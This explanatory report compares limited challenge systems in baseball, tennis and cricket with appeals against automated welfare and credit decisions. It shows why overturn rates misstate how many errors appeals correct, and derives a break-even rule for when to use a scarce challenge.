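# Limited appeals against automated decisions: evidence from sport, welfare and credit

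## How challenge systems and appeals work

An appeal is a request to review a decision already made. Courts have heard appeals for centuries, and most public agencies have some procedure for them. Professional sport adopted appeals later, in a smaller and faster form. A player who thinks an official has made a wrong call can have cameras check it on the spot, but only a few times per match. Welfare agencies and lenders now use software to make many of their decisions about individuals, who can often contest the results but face different limits from those in sport.

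In all of these settings, the *first decision* is the ruling that stands unless someone contests it, whether a person or a machine made it. A request to review it is called a *challenge* in sport and an *appeal* in welfare and credit. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or mainly. Every system has an *appeal budget*, which is whatever limits how many first decisions people can contest. In sport, it is the number of challenges shown on the scoreboard. For a benefit claimant, it is money, time and knowledge of the procedure. The agency's reviewers also have a budget, because they can review only so many cases.

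### Baseball

A pitcher throws to a batter, a catcher crouches behind the batter to receive the ball, and the home-plate umpire stands behind the catcher. When the batter does not swing, the umpire rules the pitch a *strike* or a *ball*. It is a strike if it passed through the *strike zone*, an area over home plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. The running tally is called the *count* and lists balls first, so 3-2 means three balls and two strikes. At 3-2 the umpire's next ball-or-strike call ends the batter's turn, while at 0-0 it only changes the odds of each outcome.

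Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, introduced the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) for the 2026 season. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call by tapping their cap or helmet, and ABS then makes the final decision. According to MLB (2025), twelve cameras track each pitch using Hawk-Eye, a technology also used in tennis and cricket. The scoreboard shows a graphic of the result, and the challenge takes about 15 seconds. Korea's top league had already automated all its ball-strike calls in 2024, according to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, a study of umpires and players under the American system (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026).

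Each team starts a game with two challenges. It keeps a challenge if ABS overturns the call (a *retained challenge*) and loses it if ABS confirms the call. A team can therefore make any number of successful challenges, but it only "gets the right to be wrong twice", as the producer Chris Berube said on the radio programme behind 99% Invisible's *RoboUmp Hits the Big Leagues* (2026). If the game is tied after nine innings, a team that begins an extra inning with no challenges receives one for that inning. A team that still has a challenge does not receive another, and unused extra-inning challenges do not accumulate, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026).

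MLB's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), gives the more detailed rules. A player has roughly two seconds to challenge and must decide without help from the dugout or other players. An umpire who thinks a player had help or waited too long refuses the challenge, and the team keeps it. To limit such help, MLB delays its public pitch-location data by a few seconds and forbids clubs to use their own tracking systems. If the cameras fail to track a pitch, the umpire's call stands and the team gets its challenge back. Nobody may challenge while a position player (someone who does not normally pitch) is pitching.

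ABS calls strikes by measurement, so MLB had to define the zone it measures. The zone is a flat upright rectangle above the middle of home plate. It is 17 inches wide, the same as the plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height, or from about 19 to 39 inches off the ground for a six-foot batter. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. The written rulebook describes a three-dimensional box instead. MLB tested a box and dropped it because curving pitches could nick an edge and count as strikes. It also tried a rectangle at the front of the plate, but a slow curveball could clip that zone, land in the dirt and still be a strike, which viewers would not accept. The zone that umpires had called by habit was rounder and extended a little further at the top and bottom. Lee and colleagues, drawing on an earlier history of the system, treat the ABS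 zone as a design choice shaped by technical feasibility, cost and established calling practice.

### Tennis and cricket

Tennis adopted a challenge system twenty years earlier. Human officials around the court used to decide alone whether a shot landed in or out. In October 2005 the International Tennis Federation (ITF) announced that Hawk-Eye was good enough for reviewing their calls. The following March, a tournament in Miami became the first on the professional circuit to let players challenge calls, with a review official who consulted Hawk-Eye and made the final decision, according to Scientific American's *Working Knowledge*. The original rules, as listed by the coaching site TennisOne, gave each player two challenges per set and one more in a tiebreak (the deciding game of a level set). Players lost a challenge only if it failed, and could not carry any over into the next set. The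 US Open used the same allowance that summer, the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported. In 2008 the sport's governing bodies settled on three unsuccessful challenges per set, which remained the standard, although many tournaments have since moved to fully electronic calling, which needs no challenges.

A tennis player who loses both challenges in the first set gets a new allowance in the second. A baseball team gets two for all nine innings. Cricket falls in between, with an allowance that renews every innings, which in cricket means one team's turn to bat.

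Cricket uses the Decision Review System (DRS). Two umpires stand on the field, and a third watches replays off the field. *Decision Review System (DRS)*, from the sport's governing body, the International Cricket Council (ICC), distinguishes two ways to involve the third umpire. The on-field umpires may consult the third umpire (an Umpire Review), or players may request a review (a Player Review), and only the players' requests are limited in number.

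The ICC's *Playing Conditions* for the 2026 Men's T20 World Cup set out the rules for the Player Review. Players may contest nearly any decision on whether a batter is out, as well as the calling of a no-ball (an illegal delivery). Only the batter concerned may contest an "out", and only the fielding captain may contest a "not out". To request a review, the player must make a T with the forearms within 15 seconds of the ball going dead, and the umpire gives a prompt after ten. Unlike in baseball, players may consult each other within limits. The captain may talk to the bowler and fielders, and the two batters may talk to each other, but signals from the dressing room are forbidden and the big screen may not show a replay until the time is up. The third umpire then looks for anything that should change the decision. If the third umpire cannot reach a high degree of confidence, they report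 the evidence as inconclusive and the original decision stands. The on-field umpire announces the result, so formally umpires correct their own calls.

*Leg before wicket*, or LBW, is the hardest of these decisions and relies most on tracking. Subject to some further conditions, a batter is out LBW when the ball strikes the body and would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three wooden stumps behind the batter. The tracking system reports where the ball bounced and where it struck the batter, then projects the rest of its path to predict whether it would have hit the stumps.

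The number of reviews has changed several times. In Test matches, which last up to five days, teams used to have their reviews topped up after 80 overs of six deliveries each. Rule changes in 2017, summarised by India's cricket board, the BCCI, ended the top-up and left each team two unsuccessful reviews per innings. They also brought DRS into T20 internationals, matches of 20 overs a side, with one review per innings, and let a team keep its review when the decision stood only as a marginal "umpire's call". During the pandemic, series between two countries lost their neutral umpires, and less experienced umpires stood in. To compensate, the ICC added one review per innings in every format, making three in Tests and two in one-day and T20 internationals, according to the ICC's *Two reviews per team per innings confirmed for T20 World Cup*. Gollapudi (2021), writing for ESPNcricinfo, dates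 the change to June 2020. The extra review remains in the 2026 T20 World Cup rules, which allow two unsuccessful reviews per innings, and Sportskeeda's *How many DRS Reviews are allowed in Test Cricket?* still lists three for Tests.

### Appeals in welfare and credit

Challenging a benefit decision takes longer than a player's tap on the helmet. The process differs from country to country, and a claimant may never learn that it exists. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) outlines its general stages, drawing on 65 public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. First, a person or an automated system makes a decision. The person it affects learns of the decision and of a way to contest it, and an explanation helps them judge whether to try. If they can reach a reviewer, the review leads to a new decision, which they may contest in turn until no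 further stage remains. Reviews are *internal* when the body that made the decision re-examines it, and *external* when a tribunal, a court or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints) does so.

Welfare challenges usually go through internal reconsideration and then a tribunal. The agency first writes to say that it has refused, cut or stopped a benefit, or that it wants money back. The claimant can ask the agency to reconsider, and normally a different official reviews the file. If the agency upholds its decision, the claimant can appeal to a tribunal, which is independent of the agency, hears evidence, and can substitute its own decision. Further appeals go to courts that mostly deal with points of law. In Britain, for most benefits, a claimant must ask the benefits department for a "mandatory reconsideration" before the tribunal will hear an appeal.

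An applicant can challenge a credit refusal in several ways. The lender sends a notice of the refusal, often with its main reasons, and the applicant can ask it to reconsider, perhaps with a payslip it had not seen. If the problem is in the *credit file*, the record of borrowing and repayment that a credit bureau keeps and sells to lenders, the applicant must dispute the entry with the bureau, which checks it with the company that reported it. Winning that dispute corrects the file but does not reverse the refusal, so the applicant must return to the lender, which can refuse again. After that, the applicant can make a formal complaint, first to the lender and then to an ombudsman or regulator, and finally go to court.

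The Law Council of Australia drew much the same distinction between public and private decisions in its submission to the Australian consultation. It described challenges to public bodies as going from internal review to an independent regulator and then to judicial review, and challenges to companies as going from internal dispute resolution to a regulator. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends a similar split for decisions that rely on AI, and adds that a company's appeal unit should be structurally separate. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to contest certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Lyons and colleagues report that, according to official guidance, this right requires the organisation that made the decision to review it internally, but the guidance doesn't specify how.

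None of the 65 submissions described how people should reach a reviewer, whether by online form, letter or something else. Baseball's rules, by contrast, specify the gesture for a challenge, the three people who may make it and the couple of seconds they have.

### Narrow and broad meanings of contestability

Researchers who study automated decisions call the ability to contest them *contestability*, and they disagree about how much the word covers.

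Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defend a deliberately narrow definition of contestability. They define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed or corrected, or having the procedure run again. The definition covers individual past decisions and laypeople who believe that something went wrong. Huang and Grote require the information to meet only a *triggering standard*, which is enough to start a review, and not an *overturn standard*, which is enough to reverse the decision.

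The narrow definition helps separate contesting a decision from *recourse*. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that the loan would have been approved with $5,000 more in income. That is recourse, meaning advice for the next application that assumes the refusal was correct. But if the applicant already earns the extra $5,000 and the lender had the wrong figure, the same statement is grounds for contesting the refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes the same distinction, based on whether the person regards the decision as correct.

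*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) defines contesting a decision as having someone check afterwards whether the relevant rules were followed in that case. An explanation of how the software reached its answer does not settle this, because software can work as designed and still break the law. The paper proposes that every contestable system come with a "compliance contract", a formal specification of what the system must and must not do. A reviewer can then check the records of a disputed decision against that specification.

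Broader accounts of contestability cover the whole relationship between the people who run a system and the people subject to it. Huang and Grote contrast their own view with a definition by Alfrink and colleagues, on which contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust automated decisions by keeping human intervention possible. That definition is broad enough to include whether the software should be used at all. Many of the Australian submissions also wanted people to be able to contest a system's design, its training data or its effects on a group. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* refers to "a credible second look", and its practical test is whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

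Sporting challenges offer contestability only in the narrow sense. A batter can get a pitch ruled on again but cannot use a challenge to argue that the bottom of the zone is too low. Players can raise that argument in the Joint Competition Committee, which voted to adopt ABS, but they hold only four seats alongside six owners and one umpire. A claimant who thinks the benefit formula itself is wrong usually has no place on the appeal form to say so. A count of errors corrected through sporting challenges is therefore evidence about narrow contestability and provides little evidence about the broad kind.

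### Who decides first and who corrects

The main difference between the two kinds of system is that machines correct people's decisions in sport, while people correct software's decisions in welfare and credit.

The reversal matters because it affects how far people can trust the second decision. People in a ballpark accept that the cameras locate a pitch better than the umpire can, so an overturned call ends the argument. An official with a stack of files won't necessarily do better than the software. Most of the Australian submissions still favoured human reviewers, though some of these also warned of fatigue, complacency, bias, and too many cases for too few people. Lee and colleagues point out that ABS divides authority among three parties, with the umpire judging, the player choosing whether to contest, and the system ruling. In the first round of a welfare appeal, the agency both makes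 the original decision and rules on the challenge.

The contrast is not always clear. Cricket's third umpire is a person using good equipment. Huang and Grote assume full automation to keep their argument simple, but they concede that this is unrealistic in many fields, where a human is formally required somewhere in the process. An applicant in those fields has to work out both what the software recommended and how the official interpreted it, and either could be the source of the mistake.

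Sport also has a measure of truth, one that was agreed more than discovered, as the history of the strike zone shows. For LBW decisions, cricket has even agreed on how to settle where a ball would have gone. Parts of a welfare or credit decision can be checked in a similar way, such as whether the income on file matches the payslip. But two careful doctors can disagree about whether a claimant is too ill to work, and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, since there was no loan. The compliance contract that Aler Tubella and colleagues propose is in effect an attempt to set an agreed measure for software. Their worked example is airline pricing, with rules such as "cheaper tiers must be fully booked before more expensive tiers are made available". They expect the method to work best where the regulation is clear and depends little on facts about the outside world,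 which seems to exclude much of disability assessment.

A catcher sees borderline pitches every working day and learns within seconds whether a challenge was right, while a benefit claimant may appeal once in a lifetime and wait months for the answer. In baseball, someone also has a reason to contest each kind of error, because batters want to challenge strikes and catchers want to challenge balls. In the benefit system, by contrast, a claimant whom the software wrongly approves has no reason to complain.

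Some lessons from sport still apply. Claimants and catchers with few chances to appeal, or little money for it, have to weigh the odds of winning against what the attempt will use up, even if catchers are better at it. In baseball and elsewhere, people choose which decisions to contest, so contested decisions are not a random sample, and the share that reviewers reverse does not reliably estimate the share of all decisions that are wrong. Appeals also can't correct decisions that nobody contests. If people contest 3 decisions in every 100, appeals can correct at most 3 in every 100, however good the reviewer.

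Success rates from baseball cannot be used to estimate how often benefit claimants would win an appeal, and they are even less useful for estimating how many claimants with a good case would appeal at all. In baseball, professionals challenge calls on pitches they watched from a few feet away, and each pitch is measured against a fixed rectangle.

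## Measuring how many errors an appeal system corrects

Reports on appeal systems usually lead with the overturn rate, the share of contested decisions that reviewers reverse. An appeal office can calculate it from its own files. Judging whether an appeal system works requires the correction share, the share of all wrong first decisions that end up corrected, and the overturn rate is a poor substitute for it. The correction share is much harder to calculate because it also depends on the wrong decisions that nobody contested.

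### The correction share

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if someone contests that decision and the reviewer then reverses it. So:

*correction share = chance that someone contests a wrong decision × chance that such a challenge succeeds*

Both chances concern wrong decisions only, so the chance of success is not the overturn rate, which is the share of all appeals that succeed. Suppose tennis players challenge ten calls, four of them wrong, and Hawk-Eye reverses those four. The overturn rate is 40%, but the chance that a challenge to a wrong call succeeds is 100%.

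Now take two imaginary agencies. Each makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong, and the reviewers at both never make a mistake.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decisions people contest | 100 | 1,600 |
| Decisions reviewers reverse | 50 | 800 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 50% |
| Correction share | 5% | 80% |

Agency A leaves 950 wrong decisions standing and Agency B leaves 200, yet their overturn rates are identical. Publishing the number of appeals as well would help, but readers still couldn't calculate the correction share. If Agency B had made 8,000 wrong decisions instead of 1,000, the same 1,600 appeals and 800 reversals would mean a correction share of only 10%. If reviewers make no mistakes, the correction share equals the challenge rate times the overturn rate, divided by the error rate. For Agency B that is 16% × 50% ÷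 10%, or 80%. The agency can get the challenge rate and the overturn rate from its own records, but not the error rate.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose Agency B's reviewers recognise only 600 of the 800 wrong decisions appealed to them, and also reverse 200 correct decisions. They still reverse 800 out of 1,600, so the overturn rate stays at 50%, but the correction share drops to 60% and the appeals create 200 new errors.

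### Tennis: about 28% of mistakes near the line

Calculating the share of errors that appeals correct requires a record of every decision and a separate record of the right answer. In an earlier study of tennis challenges, Ran Abramitzky and colleagues had only the umpires' match sheets, which covered the roughly 2.6% of points on which a player challenged. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, combined those records with Hawk-Eye's own data from the same tournaments, which showed where every ball bounced, whether or not a player challenged.

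The Hawk-Eye data did not include the officials' calls, so Almog and colleagues inferred them from what happened next. If a ball landed out but its hitter won the point, or the rally went on for at least three more strokes, the official must have called it in. If every ball in a rally landed in but the last player to hit one lost the point, the official must have called that last ball out. If a first serve landed in but a second serve followed, the official must have wrongly called the first serve out. Where a challenge had succeeded, they restored the official's original call before applying these tests. They also checked video of 43 matches and found that they had matched 136 of 144 challenges to the right point.

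The data include 589 men's singles matches played with challenges in force from 2006 to 2008, none of them on clay. In those matches, 14,190 balls landed within 100 mm of a line, or about one and a half ball widths. The table gives the results per 100 calls on these balls.

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
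| Mistakes corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes left standing | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |
| Correction share | 33.8% | 21.6% | 27.6% |

The combined share comes from the raw counts. Challenges corrected 297 of 879 mistaken "in" calls and 192 of 890 mistaken "out" calls, which makes 489 of 1,769, or about 28%. (Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's reading as the truth, since its reported average error is only 3.6 mm. On that assumption, a challenge to a wrong call always succeeds, so the 28% is the share of wrong calls that players challenged, and the other 72% stood because nobody challenged them. Players had two or three challenges per set and very rarely used them all, so running out of challenges explains little of why so many wrong calls went unchallenged, although some players may have been saving a challenge for later.

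The gap between the two kinds of mistake may arise partly because players gain more from correcting one than the other. A player who shows that the opponent's ball landed out normally wins the point. A player whose own good shot was called out may get only a replay, because the call stopped the rally and the umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball. Whatever the reason, the two kinds of mistake are worth reporting separately. A benefits agency would likewise need separate figures for wrong refusals and wrong awards, and the share of wrong awards corrected would be close to zero.

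These shares cover only corrections made through challenges. They leave out any change in how officials called the lines once they knew that players could challenge their calls.

### Baseball: what the season totals leave out

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, an average of 4.35 per game, and ABS overturned 5,686 calls, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The 54% is an overturn rate, as are most of the other published statistics. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* breaks challenges down by inning, count, baserunners, month, pitch location and umpire, but every table covers only pitches that players challenged.

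The breakdowns show how much the overturn rate depends on the challengers. By mid-June, players had won 55% of their challenges with the bases empty and 41% with the bases loaded. They had won 59% on the first pitch to a batter and 38% on a 3-2 count. Umpires may call pitches somewhat differently in these situations, but most of the gap more likely arises because players risk more doubtful challenges when more is at stake. An umpire's rank by overturn rate therefore depends partly on how willing players were to risk such challenges.

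Players, too, can contribute a lot without an above-average success rate. Milwaukee catcher William Contreras won 57% of his challenges, slightly below the 59% average for catchers. But he made 185 challenges, more than any other catcher, and the Associated Press lists him first among catchers in projected runs prevented.

### Classifying the pitches nobody challenged

*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) analyses individual pitches. Its main sample is 143,126 called pitches (those the umpire had to rule a ball or a strike) from 983 games played after the mid-July All-Star break. Players challenged 4,516 of these calls and won 2,468 of the challenges. ABS did not rule on the unchallenged calls, so the researchers worked out what it would have ruled.

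The analysis compared the tracked position of the ball's centre as it crossed the plate with the ABS zone, rebuilt from the top and bottom limits recorded for that batter. It allowed for the ball's radius of 1.45 inches, so a called strike was wrong if the ball missed the zone entirely, and a called ball was wrong if any part of the ball touched the zone. The analysis also included pitches thrown after a team had run out of challenges, because the team might still have had one if it had used them differently.

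The method depends on public tracking data and a reconstructed zone. An error in either can put a pitch in the wrong category, and the risk is greatest for pitches that barely touch or barely miss the zone's edge.

The study weights each wrong call by how much it changed *expected runs*, the average number of runs that teams scored in the rest of the inning from the same situation in 2023–2025. In one game, Starling Marte of Kansas City took a called third strike with two outs and runners on first and second. Tracking data showed that the pitch was outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge, so the inning ended. A successful challenge would have loaded the bases, a difference of 0.782 expected runs. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with two outs and nobody on base, which was worth 0.032. A plain count would give these two errors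 equal weight, although the uncorrected one was worth about 24 times as many expected runs.

Correcting every wrong call would have been worth 1.347 runs per game to the two teams together. Players recovered 0.452 of those runs, or about 34%. The share was higher for pitches wrongly called balls (42%) than for pitches wrongly called strikes (26%).

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues then asked how much players could have recovered with a better policy that weighs the likely gain from a challenge against the downside of losing it. The table compares that amount with what players actually recovered, per game and for both teams combined.

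| | Players' actual challenges | Calculated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Successful challenges | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Failed challenges | 2.08 | 3.45 |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |
| Share of available runs | 34% | 40% |

The policy fails far more often but still corrects more. It wins slightly more challenges, and each win is worth more on average (0.199 runs instead of 0.180). The higher value per win accounts for over half of the improvement. A coach who judged players by their overturn rate would have discouraged them from following this policy. Even a very high overturn rate doesn't show how many errors a player corrects. A player who challenged every wrong call and no correct ones would have a rate of 100%, but so would a player who challenged only one obviously wrong call all season.

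The policy's 0.536 runs per game is less certain than the players' 0.452, because the researchers had to estimate how accurately players see pitches, using past decisions to challenge or not, and assume that players would follow the policy's advice. Their 95% interval for the improvement, 0.065 to 0.103, reflects variation between games but not errors in the model. All of the run figures are calculated as if the rest of the game stayed the same, although a reversed call in the second inning would have changed the pitches that followed.

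### Choosing what to divide by

Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, also measures missed opportunities, but with a smaller denominator. It divides the runs a player gained from challenges by the runs available from all wrong calls against that player while the team still had a challenge left. The average catcher gained 40% of the available runs in 2026, and Jonah Heim gained 53%, or 14.2 of 26.8. The "challenge rate" on the site's *ABS Dashboard* similarly covers only calls that went against a team with a challenge left.

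Counting only the errors made while a team still has challenges is a fair way to judge a catcher, who cannot challenge when the team has none left. But it overstates the share of errors the whole system corrects, because it leaves out those that the limit on challenges prevented anyone from correcting. A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it calculated its correction share only among claimants who could afford to appeal.

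Lee and colleagues also looked only at calls that a team could still challenge, so their results come close to measuring the first chance in the formula directly. When the umpire was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%, depending on the distance, so even clear mistakes often went unchallenged. They caution that we cannot tell from an unchallenged call why the player let it go. The player may have agreed with the umpire, failed to notice the error, or noticed it and decided to save the challenge.

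By a rough estimate, if umpires were as accurate in 2026 as in 2025, challenges corrected 22% of their wrong calls over the whole season and left nearly 20,000 standing. The two samples that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used, from before and after the All-Star break, together contain 354,722 called pitches and almost exactly the season's total number of challenges. Players therefore challenged about 3% of all calls, and ABS reversed 1.6% of all calls. In 2025 umpires got a record 92.83% of calls right, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. At that accuracy, they would have made about 25,400 wrong calls in 2026.

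The true number was probably lower, because the official zone changed between the two seasons and Lee and colleagues found fewer wrong calls near its edges in 2026 than in an average earlier year. If umpires got only 5% of calls wrong, the correction share rises to 32%, and about 12,000 wrong calls stood. The overturn rate is 54% in both cases.

### Why welfare and credit rarely allow the calculation

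Researchers can measure how many errors appeals correct in baseball and tennis because cameras record the right answer for every decision, including those nobody contests. Welfare agencies and lenders usually have no such record.

Welfare agencies could often establish whether a decision was correct. A caseworker with the bank statements could settle whether a claimant's income was below the limit in March, for example, but agencies mostly do that work when someone appeals. They therefore learn very little about errors in decisions that nobody contests. Random audits could fill some of that gap, though less of it for matters of judgement such as fitness for work.

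The word "wrong" is also less clear here than on a tennis court. Suppose a tribunal reverses a refusal after seeing a medical report that the agency never had. The refusal was wrong in fact, because the claimant was entitled to the money, but it may have been correct on the evidence the agency had. An agency that wants to improve its software may want to exclude such cases, while a claimants' group will want to count them. Either definition is defensible if it is also applied to the decisions nobody contested. But an appeal office can't apply the claimants' definition to those decisions, because it has never seen the missing medical reports.

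Lenders also face the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Almog and colleagues give the example of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have come back to court. Deciding which releases were mistakes also requires weighing the risk of release against the harm of detention. And judges may know things that an algorithm doesn't, so a judge who disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

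The same problem arises with loans. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. After a few years it knows that 35 of the 700 borrowers defaulted, so it can count its mistaken approvals. It cannot count its mistaken refusals in the same way, because the 300 people it refused never had a loan from it to repay. It can estimate how many would have repaid with a statistical model, but only by assuming that they would have behaved like approved applicants with similar records. That assumption may be wrong, because the lender refused them for looking different in some way. The lender may also see that some of them repaid a loan from another company, but they may not be typical of the rest, since another company was willing to accept them.

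The lender therefore cannot count the errors that appeals could correct, even after some appeals succeed. If it reverses 20 refusals, it will learn whether those 20 people repay. But they chose to appeal and then persuaded a reviewer, so they may differ a good deal from the other 280.

The lender can still calculate a correction share for mistakes of fact. If it refused someone because its file showed the wrong income or another person's debts, documents can prove the mistake, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. This share would cover only errors of that kind, and the lender would still have to check refusals that nobody contested.

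### Reading an overturn rate without the truth

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims. Three hundred claimants appeal, and reviewers reverse 200 of the refusals, an overturn rate of 67%. Even if the reviewers were right every time, the appeals provide no information about the other 9,700 refusals. If all of those were correct, the agency made 200 errors and corrected them all, a correction share of 100%. If all were wrong, it made 9,900 errors and corrected 2% of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeal records don't show where the true share falls between them.

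If the reviewers are reliable, a high overturn rate shows that the agency made many errors in the decisions people contested. In this example it made at least 200, which is reason enough to look for a cause, especially if many of the reversals involve the same rule or office. But the rate does not show that 67% of all refusals were wrong, because only people with very strong cases may have thought an appeal worth the trouble, or many appellants may have brought evidence that the agency had not seen.

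A low overturn rate is even harder to interpret on its own. The first decisions may be accurate, or appealing may be so easy that many people with weak cases try it, which does no harm to those with strong ones. The rate can also be low because reviewers defer to the software or claimants don't know what evidence to bring, so wrong decisions survive appeal.

Changes over time are more useful, provided that the number and type of appeals stay about the same. If the overturn rate jumps from 20% to 50% in the month after a software update, while the appellants and reviewers stay much the same, the update is the most likely cause. The same comparison is misleading if the agency has just simplified its appeal form, because more people with doubtful cases will probably apply. The overturn rate may well fall even as the agency corrects more of its mistakes, as happened with the baseball policy.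 An agency with a target for its overturn rate would then have a reason to bring back the old form.

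## Setting the number of challenges

A player with unlimited free challenges could contest any call that might be wrong, but a player with only two must also consider how much the call matters and whether the challenge will be more useful later. A limit can therefore leave errors uncorrected even when the player has challenges left, because the player is saving them.

### The break-even probability

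Whether to challenge depends on three quantities:

- *q*, the player's estimate of the probability that a review would overturn the call
- *G*, the gain from overturning it
- *L*, the future loss if the challenge fails, which is the value of the later corrections the player can expect to miss by having one challenge fewer

A successful challenge uses nothing up, because the player keeps it. A challenge therefore brings a gain of *G* with probability *q* and a loss of *L* with probability 1 − *q*. It is worth making if

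*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *qG* > *L* − *qL*, which is the same as *q*(*G* + *L*) > *L*. So the player should challenge if

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. If the gain equals the future loss, the player should challenge only when more than 50% sure that the umpire was wrong. If the gain is nine times the future loss, being more than 10% sure is enough.

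Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012) derived this rule in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, measuring *G* and *L* as changes in a player's chance of winning the match. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues measure both in expected runs. They apply the rule to a called third strike that Starling Marte let stand and a first-pitch strike that Nathaniel Lowe challenged successfully. Both calls came in the first inning, when the batter's team still had two challenges.

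| | Marte | Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an overturned call (*G*) | 0.782 runs | 0.032 runs |
| Future loss from a failed challenge (*L*) | 0.090 runs | 0.085 runs |
| Break-even probability | 0.090 / 0.872 = 10.3% | 0.085 / 0.117 = 72.6% |

The future loss is nearly the same in both cases, so almost all of the difference comes from the gain. Marte should have challenged even if the umpire was probably right. The pitch missed the zone by 2.43 inches, but the model assumes batters typically misjudge location by about 2.9 inches. A batter who perceived the pitch exactly where it was would therefore put the chance of an overturn at only 39%, still almost four times the break-even probability. Across the impressions a batter might have had, the policy recommends a challenge 95% of the time for Marte's pitch and less than 1% of the time for Lowe's. Lowe's challenge succeeded, but it was not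 worth the risk unless Lowe was unusually sure the call was wrong.

### Finding the future loss

A team can calculate *L* by working backwards from the end of the game. Suppose it has one challenge left, every remaining close call has a 50% chance of being wrong, and correcting a wrong call is worth 0.10 runs. On the last close call, a failed challenge loses the team nothing, so it should challenge, for an expected gain of 0.05 runs. On the call before that, a failed challenge would forfeit those 0.05 runs. The break-even probability is therefore 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%, which is below 50%, so the team should still challenge.

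The team can expect to gain 0.075 runs over the last two calls, because half the time it gains 0.10 on the first and goes on to the last with an expected gain of another 0.05. That 0.075 is the future loss for the call before those two, and the same calculation can be repeated for each earlier call back to the start of the game. The method also works for a team with two challenges.

| Close calls still to come | *L*, one challenge left | Break-even, one left | *L*, two challenges left | Break-even, two left |
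|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.050 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.075 | 43% | 0.025 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.088 | 47% | 0.050 | 33% |

The future loss from a failed challenge shrinks as the game goes on, because fewer calls remain that the team might want to challenge. The loss is larger for the last challenge than for the one before it, because a team with none left cannot contest the next bad call.

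Pipping-Gamón and colleagues did this calculation with the calls that teams faced in 1,442 games from the first part of the 2026 season. They used the range of gains and probabilities that teams faced at each stage of a game, depending on the inning, the number of outs and whether the team was batting or fielding, rather than a fixed gain and probability. A tied game has no fixed last pitch to start from, so they repeated the calculation until the values settled.

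For a home batter with a 0.10-run correction at stake and no outs in the first inning, the break-even probability is about 47% with two challenges left and 61% with one. Under the formula, those percentages imply a future loss of about 0.09 runs from the first failure and 0.16 from the second. This suggests that, for a team that uses its challenges well, having one at the start of a game is worth about 0.16 runs and a second adds about 0.09. A third would presumably add even less, since it would help only after two failures.

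A baseball team uses the same challenges for batting and fielding, so a batter's failed challenge leaves fewer for the catcher and the other batters. In one 2026 game, Seattle's Randy Arozarena lost both of the team's challenges in a single turn at bat in the first inning, so the team could not challenge a bad call against a teammate in the ninth.

The rule also depends on what the team wants to maximise. A team maximising expected runs values a run equally in a tied game and a rout, but one that cares about its chance of winning may weigh the loss of an early challenge more heavily. Arizona asked its players not to challenge in the first five innings unless they were certain, so that they would still have a challenge if a bad call could decide the game late. By early July 2026, its players had the third-highest success rate in the league and were tied for the fewest challenges.

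### How well tennis players use their challenges

Abramitzky and colleagues tested whether professionals follow the rule. Their main sample has 2,008 challenges by 158 players at 35 men's tournaments in 2006–2008. They had no record of unchallenged points, so they inferred players' willingness to challenge from success rates, reasoning that players who are more willing to challenge lose a larger share of their challenges. The inference assumes that doubtful calls are equally likely to be wrong at every stage of a match.

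Players won 38% of their challenges overall. They won 56% when one player led a game 40–0 and the point mattered little, but 33% at 40–40. In tiebreaks, where points matter more and the set is nearly over, they won 27%, compared with 39% in ordinary games. The importance of a point and the future loss each had a separate effect on players' decisions, in the direction the rule predicts. For example, players' success rates were roughly 5 to 15 percentage points lower when they had two challenges left instead of one.

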